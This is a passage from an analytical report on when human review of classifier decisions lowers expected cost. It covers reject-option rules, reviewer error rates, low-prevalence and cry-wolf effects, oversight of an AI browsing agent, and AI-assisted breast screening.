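Computer scientists call this arrangement a *reject option*, because the classifier leaves some cases undecided. Chow (1957) assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct answers in a system for recognising printed characters, and Chow (1970) set out the trade-off between errors and rejections. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for two classes. If both kinds of error cost 1, the classifier should reject a case when p lies between k and 1 − k. This is the band above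 with equal costs, and it disappears at k = 0.5, when a coin toss costs no more than a rejection.

The ceiling on the price is another reason to doubt the break-even prices that Singh and colleagues report. Their highest is 4.35, but with calibrated probabilities and the best threshold, reviewing a case in that setting could be worth at most 0.98. Their lowest, 0.82, is just below its ceiling of 0.83, so almost every reviewed case would have to be right at the threshold. The automatic system in the comparison was therefore probably using poor probabilities, and better calibration might have achieved part of the saving without a reviewer.

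Their method also chooses cases differently, using a form of *conformal prediction*, which identifies the plausible labels for a new case from past cases. The system keeps a label unless the case looks more unusual than about 90% of past cases with that label, and it sends the case for review when both labels remain or neither does. The 90% level is a reliability target, so unlike the edges of the band, it does not automatically move when the price of review changes.

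### Allowing for the reviewer's mistakes

A real reviewer sometimes gets a case wrong, and the organisation then pays for both the review and the error. If the reviewer gives a positive label to a share a1 of the positives they see and a share a0 of the negatives, a review costs

k + p·(1 − a1)·C_FN + (1 − p)·a0·C_FP

The next table compares this cost with that of the cheaper automatic decision, using the reviewer from the running example (a1 = 0.9, a0 = 0.2) and the same prices as before. A negative saving means review raises the expected cost.

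| Probability p | Cheaper automatic decision and its cost | Saving from a perfect reviewer | Saving from the example's reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Clear, 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| 2% | Clear, 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.12 |
| 5% | Clear, 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 9% | Clear, 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 20% | Flag, 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| 50% | Flag, 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 95% | Flag, 0.05 | −0.05 | −1.01 |

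For the reviewer in the example, the band shrinks to probabilities between about 3% and 39%. It shrinks mostly at the top, because the reviewer wrongly rejects one true positive in ten and each of those errors costs 10. Sending this reviewer a case with a probability of 50% would raise the expected cost, even though such a case may seem the obvious one to review.

The lower edge almost matches the example's original threshold, so the main change is to accept the strongest flags without review. Under the two-normal model, about 163 flags have a probability above 39%, and about 123 of them are correct. If the reviewer sees only the other flags, the number of reviews falls from 670 to about 507 and the total cost from 545 to about 439. The calculation assumes that the reviewer's error rates are the same for weak and strong flags, which may not be true of real reviewers.

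Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives a simpler rule for software that reads documents such as invoices. Let q be the probability that the software's output is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and e the probability that an error remains after review. Accepting the output costs (1 − q)·L on average and reviewing it costs k + e·L, so review pays when

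q < 1 − e − k/L

Suppose that misreading an invoice total costs $200, a review costs $4, and 3% of totals are still wrong after review. Review then lowers the expected cost when the probability that a total is right is below 1 − 0.03 − 4/200, or 0.95. If a total is 90% likely to be right, the expected cost is $20 to accept it and $10 to review it, so a person should check it. If it is 97% likely to be right, the expected cost of accepting it falls to $6, so it should be accepted without review.

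The rule assigns the same loss to the software's errors and the reviewer's. That is reasonable for an invoice total but can fail for a binary classifier, because the software's error on a flag is a false alarm, while a reviewer who wrongly overturns a flag causes a miss. For example, a flag might have a 50% probability of being correct and go to a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time on both classes. With L = 1, the rule recommends reviewing any flag less than 80% likely to be correct, including this one. But if the loss from a miss is 10 times that from a false alarm (r = 10), the expected cost is 0.50 for accepting the flag and 0.65 for reviewing it.

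### Break-even accuracy on the Columbia River

Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by pricing the reviewer's mistakes by class. Writing A for the reviewer's accuracy, their rule sends a case to review when

(probability that the label is wrong) × (cost of that error) > k + (1 − A)·[p·C_FN + (1 − p)·C_FP]

In the river example, a miss costs as much as 100 reviews and a false alarm as much as three. If the reviewer is always right, a day that the classifier labels safe for salmon is worth reviewing when the label has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, and a day labelled too warm is worth reviewing when that chance is above 33%.

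The test of the rule covered 1,208 days from 2015 onwards, and the classifier was right on 92.7% of them. A second model estimated the chance of an error from six kinds of signal, including disagreement among the classifier's component models and how unusual the day's measurements were. This model ranked errors slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did, with an AUC of 0.889 against 0.869. Yet it led to a higher daily cost, 0.567 against 0.416, because it sent 44% of days to review rather than 31%. It had only 1,195 days to learn from, including about 98 errors, which is very little data for telling a risk just below 1% from one just above it.

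By the accuracy test given earlier, the reviewer's break-even accuracy was 93.05%, the classifier's accuracy on the reviewed days. In simulations, overall accuracy was 91.3% with a reviewer who was right 90% of the time and 93.6% with one who was right 95% of the time. The classifier was about as accurate on the reviewed days as on all days, because the rule selects days by how costly an error would be as well as how likely it is.

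With the same days under review, the daily cost was 0.567 with a perfect reviewer and 1.994 with one who was right 70% of the time. The automatic system with a tuned threshold had a daily cost of 0.596. Since the review policy's cost rises linearly with the reviewer's error rate, the reviewer must be right on more than about 99.4% of cases for the policy to beat the tuned threshold. Allowing for the reviewer's errors when choosing cases lowers the cost at 70% accuracy to 1.563, which is still far above 0.596.

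The rule does badly here partly because it compares review with the classifier's existing label, which is positive only when p is above one half. For a day with a 30% probability of being too warm and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the expected cost is 30 for clearing the day and about 4.2 for reviewing it, so the rule sends it to review. But flagging the day without review would cost only 2.1. Comparing review with whichever automatic decision has the lower expected cost, as in the table above, fixes this.

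### When reviewers cannot check every case

The band may contain more cases than the reviewers have time for. Yu and colleagues prove that an organisation that can review n cases should choose those with the largest expected savings, and stop early if reviewing the remaining cases is not expected to save anything. Each additional review is then expected to save no more than the one before. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), a work on quantum measurement, reaches the same conclusion from Chow's results, that rejecting cases reduces errors fastest at the start.

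In the running example, a perfect reviewer with time for about 400 cases should review those with probabilities between 5% and 50%. This saves 257 of the possible 365, and the next 820 reviews save only the remaining 108. Reviewing cases at random would raise the expected cost, because an average case has an expected error cost of 0.058 at the best threshold, less than the 0.1 price of a review.

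In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) study the same problem with two thresholds. The system clears cases below the lower threshold, flags cases above the upper one and sends the rest to a person. If the goal is accuracy, the value of reviewing a case is the smaller of p and 1 − p, so the best cases to review are those with p closest to 50%. If the two kinds of error have different costs, the best cases are those near the classifier's cost-based threshold, which is 9% in the running example.

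Muric and Minton tested 900 pairs of thresholds on simulated batches of 10,000 cases, aiming for a high F1 score. When the classifier's scores clustered evenly near 0 and 1, the best pair reached an F1 of about 0.93 with 20% of cases reviewed, and further reviews raised F1 by less and less. On scores from their company's record-matching system, the method predicted an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of cases reviewed. They didn't have the correct answers for these records, so the prediction depends on the scores being calibrated.

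All of these results assume a perfect reviewer, which affects the choice of cases as well as the predicted gains. Muric and Minton tried only lower thresholds of 50% or less and upper thresholds of 50% or more. That excludes the best band for the fallible reviewer above, 3% to 39%, because its upper threshold is below 50%.

Reviewers may also differ in skill and cost. *Jointly Minimizing the Expected Costs of Review for Responsiveness and Privilege* (Oard, Sebastiani and Vinjumur, 2018) covers lawsuits in which junior lawyers check whether documents are relevant and more expensive senior lawyers check whether they are legally protected. Its method ranks documents by expected cost and determines when to stop each kind of review. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that predicts how likely each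 reviewer is to be right about each case, then assigns all the cases together within each reviewer's workload limit. With teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, this method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods.

### When a heavier workload causes more mistakes

Ranking by expected saving assumes that reviewing one more case does not affect the others. But a reviewer with a fixed amount of time has less time for each case as the number of cases grows. In the running example with 507 reviews, suppose that a heavier workload raises a0 by one percentage point and lowers a1 by one. This adds about 10 to the total cost, as much as the reviewer saves by checking 30 cases that each have a probability of 20%.

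In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) let the reviewer's TPR and FPR vary with the number of cases in a batch. For each possible workload, their method calculates every case's expected saving using the TPR and FPR at that workload, selects the cases with the largest savings, and adds those savings up. It then chooses the workload with the highest total.

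They tested the method on a simulated radar screen, where volunteers had two minutes to classify a group of objects as hostile or not by following a decision tree. Someone who followed the tree perfectly would have a TPR of 87% and an FPR of 4.6%, compared with 81% and 18% for the automatic classifier. In a first experiment, with usable data from 18 people, Kaza and colleagues measured performance at workloads of 6, 9, 12 and 15 objects. The results roughly matched a simple model in which people classify one object every 12 seconds and the system guesses the labels of any left over. By that model, someone given 15 objects has a TPR of about 75% and an FPR of about 20%, both worse than the classifier's.

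In a second experiment, with usable data from 14 people, a false alarm cost 8 and a miss cost 12. Choosing cases for review by expected saving led to significantly lower costs than sending seven random objects from each batch of 30, though random selection is a weak comparison. The choice of cases probably explains most of the gain, since in a separate simulation, a policy that chose cases by expected saving but kept the workload constant did almost as well as the full method.

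Delay can also raise the expected cost. Singh and colleagues point out that the review queue grows without limit if cases arrive faster than staff can finish them. They suggest reviewing a smaller share of cases when capacity is short, and warn that tired reviewers may make more mistakes.

### A simulation of food assistance payments

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) applies these ideas to the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. From October 2027, a state must pay part of the cost of benefits if its payment error rate (overpayments plus underpayments, as a share of benefits) is 6% or more. States can reduce this rate by having experienced staff check cases before payment, but staff cannot check every case.

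The simulation uses audited cases from 2024 and compares three ways of directing the checks:

- Risk-based review uses a statistical model to rank households by their chance of an error. The reviewer then searches chosen parts of each file, such as earned income. Each part takes 10 minutes, and the reviewer has a 50% chance of correcting all the errors in it.
- AI-based review has a language model flag specific discrepancies. It flags 80% of the errors that documents could reveal, and 80% of its flags are correct. Checking a flag takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time.
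- Combined review checks the AI's flags first, starting with the riskiest households, and then searches the files of households without flags.

These percentages are assumptions, since no language model processed real case files in the study. Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above the 6% limit, combined review brought 26 below it, risk-based review 25 and AI-based review 19. Where both risk-based and combined review succeeded, risk-based review typically cost about seven times as much as combined review.

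Chohlas-Wood then varied how often the reviewer corrects a real error that the AI has flagged. The last column, calculated from the stated assumptions, shows how much checking each correction takes.

| Real flagged errors corrected | Below 6% with AI-based review | Below 6% with combined review | Minutes of checking per correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 of 27 | 24 of 27 | 10.4 |
| 80% | 19 of 27 | 26 of 27 | 7.8 |
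| 100% | 21 of 27 | 27 of 27 | 6.3 |

In the combined system, a reviewer's failure to correct a flagged error does more harm than the AI's failure to flag it. Combined review still succeeds in 25 jurisdictions when the AI's detection rate falls to 60%, because a person may later search the files of households with no flags. Households with a flag get no further search, so any error the reviewer fails to correct remains. Combined review's cost advantage over risk-based review depends partly on the assumption that ordinary searches often fail. If they succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, risk-based review costs 2.8 times as much as combined review, rather than seven times as much.

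The simulation assumes that reviewers never change a correct payment into a wrong one, so a false flag only wastes five minutes. At the assumed rates, one flag in five is false, so even occasional mistakes of this kind would offset some of the benefit of review. Chohlas-Wood notes that incorrect flags could also lead to burdensome requests for documents or delay people's benefits, neither of which the simulation measures.

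### When the probabilities are wrong

Every rule in this section relies on *p*. If the scores are badly calibrated, the system can send the wrong cases to review even when the scores rank the cases correctly. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are inexact estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes setting a separate threshold for each class in that situation.

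A change in prevalence alone can put the review band in the wrong place. As explained earlier, training on a half-positive sample makes scores much too high at a prevalence of 2%. In the running example, a band from 0.01 to 0.90 on the uncorrected scores would cover actual probabilities from 0.02% to about 16%. The system would send about 5,230 cases to review, most of them almost certainly negative, and would flag many uncertain cases without review. Even with a perfect reviewer, the total cost would be about 657, more than the 577 for the classifier alone with correct probabilities and the best threshold.

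Confident errors are the hardest to catch, because the system never sends them to a reviewer. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2025) compares two classifiers with the same accuracy and AUC. Each gives one negative case too high a score, 0.7 in the first and 0.8 in the second. If people review scores between 0.25 and 0.75, they will see the first error but not the second.

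In the river study, Yu and colleagues deliberately made one classifier overconfident. Choosing the days to review by its lowest confidence cost 1.478 per day, while choosing them with the separate model of its errors cost 0.566. The error model beat raw confidence for only six of 12 ordinary classifiers. A simpler method, recalibrating confidence separately for each predicted label, did about as well as the error model, so most of the benefit probably came from recalibration.

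Recalibration on old data does not help much when conditions change. Yu and colleagues applied the system to ten other river stations without retraining it, and its error rate rose to between 34% and 83%. The confidence rule still sent only 8% to 36% of days to review, and it did not have the lowest cost at any station. A safeguard that checked whether the measurements resembled the training data marked every day at every station as unfamiliar, so it sent them all to review. With a perfect reviewer and unlimited capacity, this policy had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, but it could not identify the days that most needed review. When the researchers limited reviews to a fixed share of days, and the reviewer was right 80% or 90% of the time, another policy always did at least as well.

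## Do reviewers' error rates stay fixed when the classifier or the prevalence changes?

The confirmation and reversal rates describe how reviewers respond to a particular set of cases, and changing the threshold, the prevalence or the classifier changes that set. But the break-even conditions treat both rates as constants. An organisation measures them once, then uses them to predict what review would do after any of these changes.

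### A stricter threshold leaves harder mistakes

Face recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold. Its FPR, which specialists call the false match rate, is the share of pairs showing different people that it reports as matches. Edakoth and colleagues measured how well people catch these false matches when the software runs at different thresholds.

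The researchers used four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy and nearly nine million pairs of high-quality photographs. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds that give false match rates of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. These thresholds divide the scores between them into three bands, which represent lower, medium and higher security settings. From each band, the researchers took the three highest-scoring pairs of different people. They added the three lowest-scoring pairs of the same person that still passed the strictest threshold.

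The reviewers were 801 volunteers with no training in comparing faces. Each judged 12 pairs from one algorithm on a seven-point scale, from certainly different people to certainly the same person. They had no time limit and did not see the algorithm's answer. An answer of "not sure" counted as "different".

| Pairs | Share that reviewers accepted as the same person | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Different people, lower setting | 8.5% | 1.81 |
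| Different people, medium setting | about 10% (calculated from d′) | 1.70 |
| Different people, higher setting | 21% | 1.24 |
| Same person | 67% | |

Reviewers therefore rejected 91.5% of the false matches at the lower setting and 79% at the higher one. Edakoth and colleagues write that detection fell by more than half, which conflicts with these figures. Instead, the share of false matches that reviewers accepted more than doubled.

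A stricter threshold lets fewer false matches through, but the remaining ones show people who look more alike, to reviewers as well as to the software. The confirmation rate for true negatives, a0, therefore rises with the threshold. It also varied with the algorithm. At the higher threshold, the published d′ values and criteria imply that reviewers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms and 29% from another. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers consider how well people can check an algorithm's matches as well as how accurate the algorithm is. The advice is sensible, but each algorithm contributed only three false matches per threshold, so one or two pairs of lookalikes could explain the difference.

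### What the face-matching rates imply for cost

In this task a positive is a pair that shows the same person, so a false match is a false positive and a rejected true match is a miss. Suppose the algorithm accepts 99% of true matches, roughly what the four in the experiment achieved. If reviewers confirm 67% of those, review lowers the TPR from 0.99 to about 0.66. With free review and a million pairs of each kind, the break-even formula gives:

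| False match rate | False matches before review | False matches removed | True matches lost | Review pays if a false match costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 915 | 326,700 | about 360 false rejections |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 7.9 | 326,700 | about 41,000 false rejections |

Most of the difference between the rows comes from the hundredfold drop in the number of false matches to catch. The reviewers' weaker detection at the stricter setting raises the break-even cost by only about 16%.

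The experiment used the hardest true matches available, so people would probably confirm far more than 67% of ordinary ones, and the table overstates the loss. But false matches are so rare here that even a very small loss can outweigh the benefit. If reviewers wrongly rejected 1% of true matches instead of 33%, review would still lower the expected cost only if a false match cost more than about 11 times as much as a false rejection at the looser threshold, or about 1,250 times as much at the stricter one.

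The result depends heavily on the share of pairs that show the same person. When software searches a database for one face, nearly all of its comparisons involve different people. With 10,000 of these for every same-person pair, review at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 lowers the expected cost if a false match costs more than about 4% as much as a false rejection. At 1 in 100,000, a false match has to cost more than about four times as much. The same reviewers could therefore raise the expected cost of one-to-one identity checks and lower that of a database search, if their error rates are the same in both.

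Harder mistakes also affect the earlier calculation in which adding a reviewer to a classifier with a well-tuned threshold raised the cost from 577 to 604. That calculation kept a1 at 0.90 and a0 at 0.20, although a stricter threshold leaves flags that look more convincing. If a1 rose to 0.92 and a0 to 0.25, the cost with review would be about 582. Review would still raise the cost, but by about 5 instead of 27.

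### People miss more positives when positives are rare

Changes in prevalence can alter a reviewer's error rates even if individual cases look the same. People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to find a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The effect also occurs in experts. In an experiment described in *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, radiologists missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work but 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

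Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each was between a condition in which 1% to 30% of displays contained a target and one in which 40% to 60% did. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one. Their response criterion was 1.80 standard deviations higher, while their sensitivity (d′) showed no reliable change. The criterion difference grew by about 0.05 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference in prevalence.

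The average may be too high because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. It may also be too high because Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. But Caruso and colleagues expect nearly all future experiments to find a shift in the same direction. They also found no significant difference between novices and professionals.

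The misses may also have causes other than a stricter cut-off. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that people also decide more quickly that nothing is there when targets are rare. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people at prevalences of 10% and 50%, and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention. The cause matters for fixing the problem, because telling reviewers to accept weaker evidence won't help those who have stopped looking.

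The rarity of each kind of target seems to matter as well as the overall rate. The Association for Psychological Science reports in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* that players of an airport-screening game looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer of insurance claims may likewise catch the usual frauds and miss an unusual kind, so an average confirmation rate could hide a serious weakness.

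### Do people adjust too much or too little?

The low-prevalence effect is compatible with the "sluggish beta" mentioned earlier, the finding that people adjust their cut-offs too little, because an ideal observer would also miss more targets when targets are rare. Meyer and Kuchar cite examples of sluggish beta from factory inspection, dental X-rays and the detection of military targets.

Suppose a person misses 7% of the targets at a prevalence of 50% and raises false alarms on 7% of the other displays. The second figure is an assumption, chosen to make the two error rates equal. In the two-normal model, this person has a d′ of about 2.95. If prevalence falls to 1%, the strength of evidence they require should rise by a factor of 99, whatever the cost ratio. With their d′ unchanged, they would then miss about 53% of the targets. Someone who misses only 30% has moved the cut-off about 60%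 as far as they should.

Whether 30% is too many therefore depends on the costs. At a prevalence of 1%, this cut-off is right if a miss costs about six times as much as a false alarm. For a weapon in a suitcase, the ratio is presumably far higher, so the cut-off is much too strict. But it was also too strict for that ratio at 50% prevalence, when the reviewer treated both errors as equally bad. The underlying problem is then that the reviewer's cut-off does not reflect the organisation's costs, and a low prevalence makes the consequences more visible.

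To adjust to a new prevalence, people also have to notice it. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, asked people to judge whether coloured dots, on a scale from purple to blue, were blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the scale, but only a tenth of the next 400 did, and nobody announced the change. The results from 51 participants went in opposite directions:

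- When participants learned after each answer whether it was right, they became stricter and called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue.
- Without this feedback, they became looser and called more of them blue.

Participants' d′ hardly changed in either condition. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and correct for that, while people without feedback notice only that they are saying "blue" less often and compensate by saying it more readily. A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, gave similar results, except that participants who had feedback in the first half of the session did not loosen their criterion when it stopped.

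In the meta-analysis, feedback after every answer enlarged the shift by nearly one standard deviation. Caruso and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on matching unfamiliar faces in which the low-prevalence effect appeared only with feedback, and they warn that laboratory studies may exaggerate the effect for jobs where feedback is rare. Feedback is rare in many review jobs, so an organisation can't assume that its reviewers will become stricter when positives become rarer. They may not change, or may even become looser.

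Attempts to remove the low-prevalence effect have had limited success. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as stubborn. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only one helped people detect more of the rare targets. It inserted short bursts of trials with common targets and feedback into long stretches with rare targets and no feedback, and it also increased false alarms. A manager could use such bursts to move reviewers' cut-offs closer to what the costs require. But if the bursts change nothing except the cut-off, they lower expected cost only when the old one was too strict.

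### The mix that the reviewer sees

Reviewers are affected by the prevalence of positives among the cases they check, which can differ greatly from the prevalence in the population. In the running example, 2% of all cases are positive, compared with 27% of flagged cases and 0.2% of cleared ones. The 27% is near the top of the range that Caruso and colleagues counted as low prevalence, so the effect should be modest for a reviewer who checks flagged cases. A reviewer who checks cleared cases sees positives far less often than participants did in most of the experiments, which used prevalences of 2% to 5%.

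This makes it risky to measure a reviewer on a convenient test set. In the running example, the reviewer reverses 50% of the misses and 1% of the correct clearances. Suppose the organisation had instead tested the same person on cleared cases of which half were misses, and the person had used a neutral cut-off. With the same d′, they would have reversed 88% of the misses and 12% of the correct clearances. From these rates, the organisation would expect the reviewer to find about 18 misses and add 1,140 false positives in the real pile, instead of 10 and 93. The break-even cost ratio for free review would appear to be about 65 rather than 9.3, so the organisation might reject a reviewer who was worth having.

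Assuming fixed rates can also overstate the benefit of review. An earlier table showed that, at 0.2% prevalence, free review of flags lowers expected cost at any cost ratio below 222 if the reviewer's rates are the same as at 2%. But only 3.5% of flags are correct at the lower prevalence. If the reviewer responds by moving their cut-off half as far as an ideal observer would, with d′ unchanged, they would confirm about 77% of the correct flags instead of 90%, and 8% of the false ones instead of 20%. The break-even ratio would then fall to about 110. At r = 10, however, review would save slightly more than with fixed rates, because the savings from removing more false positives would exceed the cost of losing more true positives.

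Changing the classifier also changes the mix of cases reviewers see. If a new model kept the TPR at 0.90 but cut the FPR from 0.05 to 0.01, the share of correct flags would rise from 27% to 65%. In face recognition, with equal numbers of true and false pairs and a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, only about one match in a thousand would be false. The volunteers in the face-matching experiment, by contrast, saw three false pairs for every true one. Edakoth and colleagues acknowledge that this mix may have made people readier to answer "different", so reviewers in a real identity check might accept more true matches and also more false ones.

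### Seeing the machine's answer first

Edakoth and colleagues hid the algorithm's decisions to measure how well people could detect its errors unaided. In most review jobs, people see the decision before they start and may accept errors that they would have caught alone. This may have happened to Shi and colleagues' participants when Gemini helped them.

Computer-aided detection marks suspicious areas on a medical image. Correct marks help people find more cancers, but incorrect ones make their searches worse. Experiments have tested whether it matters if people search the image before seeing the marks. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared showing the marks together with the image and showing them only after participants had searched it themselves. Searching first led to fewer misses overall with no increase in false alarms, so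 the gain probably reflects better use of the evidence rather than a looser cut-off. In another experiment, few participants chose to see the marks when given the option.

Reviewers' error rates can also depend on how the machine presents its answer. *The message matters* found that changing a yes-or-no recommendation affected how well people detected rare cancers. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* examines whether the way people learn about the system's mistakes can reduce their over-reliance on it. Confirmation rates measured with one screen design may therefore not apply to another, even with the same classifier and reviewers.

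People should rely on advice according to its quality, but they do so only loosely. Meyer and Kuchar describe simulated production tasks in which participants kept responding to warnings that were unrelated to the state of the system. In another experiment, people relied so heavily on a highly accurate visual cue that they paid less attention to a sound that was easier to detect than the cue. People trusted the aids too much in these cases, but they usually neglect good aids. Reviewers may therefore trust an upgraded classifier either too little or too much, at least until they have learned how it behaves.

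### False alarms and pressure of work

Frequent false alarms can teach people to ignore alarms, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Researchers distinguish *compliance*, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which is trusting that all is well when it doesn't. False alarms should weaken compliance, and misses should weaken reliance. When a reviewer of flags complies less, both a1 and a0 fall, so the reviewer rejects more false positives but also more true ones.

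Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, tested this with 24 student pilots. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target, as a stand-in for flying, while watching a traffic display for aircraft on a conflicting course. An alert system helped them but was wrong about a quarter of the aircraft. For 12 pilots, it made as many misses as false alerts. For the other 12, a lower threshold produced four times as many false alerts as misses.

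| | Equal errors | Mostly false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Misses and false alerts per 80 aircraft | 10 and 10 | 4 and 16 |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 78% | 72% |
| d′ of the alert system | 1.33 | 1.54 |
| d′ of the pilots using it | 1.89 | 3.38 |
| Error on the flying task | 274 | 245 |

(The first three rows describe the version of the system with a simple on-off alert. The last two average over this version and one with an intermediate warning.)

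The pilots who received more false alerts responded about a second later in some conditions, such as when the flying task was easy, but not overall. They also flew more accurately and detected conflicts much better. Wickens and Colcombe think the delay may have helped, because a conflict becomes clearer as the aircraft approach each other, but they say much of the improvement remains unexplained. The two groups were small and came from separate experiments, so other differences between the pilots may have contributed.

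This only weakly supports loosening a classifier's threshold. Even with the looser threshold, more than 70% of the alerts were correct, and Wickens and Colcombe warn that the cry-wolf effect could grow where most alerts are false. In the running example, only 27% of the flags are correct. Waiting also doesn't make an insurance claim clearer unless new information arrives. However, a reviewer who becomes more sceptical of flags as their accuracy falls is partly doing what the two-threshold policy calls for. The cry-wolf effect raises the expected cost only if the reviewer discounts the flags by more than their lower accuracy justifies.

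The evidence that time pressure changes error rates is mixed. Caruso and colleagues compared search tasks with no time limit, limits of 8 to 12 seconds and limits under 6 seconds. They found no significant difference, though they had expected tighter limits to make people stricter and less able to detect rare targets. They note that tasks with short limits often have simpler displays, which could hide the effect. In the experiments with pilots, an unstable cursor nearly doubled the error on the flying task. It slowed the pilots' responses to conflicts in the first experiment but did not measurably lower their overall d′ in either experiment.

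These results concern pressure within a single short task, so they don't rule out the decline that Kaza and colleagues modelled at heavier workloads. If an organisation doubles the number of flags per shift, its old confirmation rates may not hold, even if its reviewers can work faster.

### Checking an AI agent's work

Reviewers increasingly check the result of a long series of actions rather than a single label. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of people overseeing Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an AI agent uses a web browser to carry out tasks. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

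In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves and could intervene. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer.

The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. A flowchart showed its steps, a short text linked each statement to evidence, and a checklist set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants then judged whether the agent's answer was correct.

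| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% |
| Text with evidence | 52% | 83% |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% |

The participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart shows clearly that the agent took sensible steps but can hide a mistake within a step. The differences between the summaries are only suggestive, because each percentage for wrong answers comes from 23 judgements and each summary had its own set of tasks.

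For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into a new display and compared it with the agent's ordinary record of its actions, balancing the tasks across the two. Half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy rose only from 73% with the ordinary record to 77% with the new display. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that accuracy rose only because they rejected two correct answers with the ordinary record and none with the new display.

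Participants who caught an error did so faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it, rating their confidence 4.8 out of 7 on average, up from 3.6. An organisation that judged the display by reviewers' speed and confidence would therefore have seen a clear improvement, although the same number of errors got through.

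These rates come from a set of answers, half of them wrong, and errors become rarer as agents improve. Suppose only one answer in 20 were wrong and the rates for the ordinary display still applied. Out of 100 answers, reviewers would catch about three of the five wrong ones and reject about eight of the 95 correct ones. Review would lower the expected cost only if accepting a wrong answer cost at least three times as much as rejecting a correct one, not counting the roughly four minutes each check took. If the research on rare targets applies here, reviewers who receive feedback would reject fewer correct answers but also catch fewer wrong ones.

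## What did human review do to errors in screening clinics and public agencies?

We need a working system's error rates with and without a reviewer to tell whether the reviewer lowered its expected cost. Few organisations publish both. Breast screening comes closest, because many programmes already have two people read every mammogram, and researchers can replace one of them with an AI system. Public agencies often have usable records only of the cases that somebody flagged.

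### A radiologist after an AI system

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), five radiologists and a commercial AI system read mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer, and marked anything suspicious. Four other radiologists then read all the images with one set of marks visible, and could accept, dismiss or add marks. The marks came from the AI for a random half of the cases and from one of the first five radiologists for the rest. The second reader made the final decision on both flagged and cleared cases, so this was full review.

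The next table applies the results to 1,000 women at a prevalence of 0.6%, so that six have cancer.

| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found | False recalls | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 83.6% | 71.5% | 5.0 | 283 | 0 |
| AI, then a radiologist | 85.2% | 79.5% | 5.1 | 203 | 1,000 |
| One radiologist alone | 84.3% | 84.5% | 5.1 | 154 | 1,000 |
| Two radiologists in turn | 90.7% | 83.6% | 5.4 | 163 | 2,000 |

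(The abstract gives 85.2% and 79.5% as the AI's own rates, but the results section shows that they are the rates after the second reading. The study scored each breast separately, so applying its rates to women is an approximation.)

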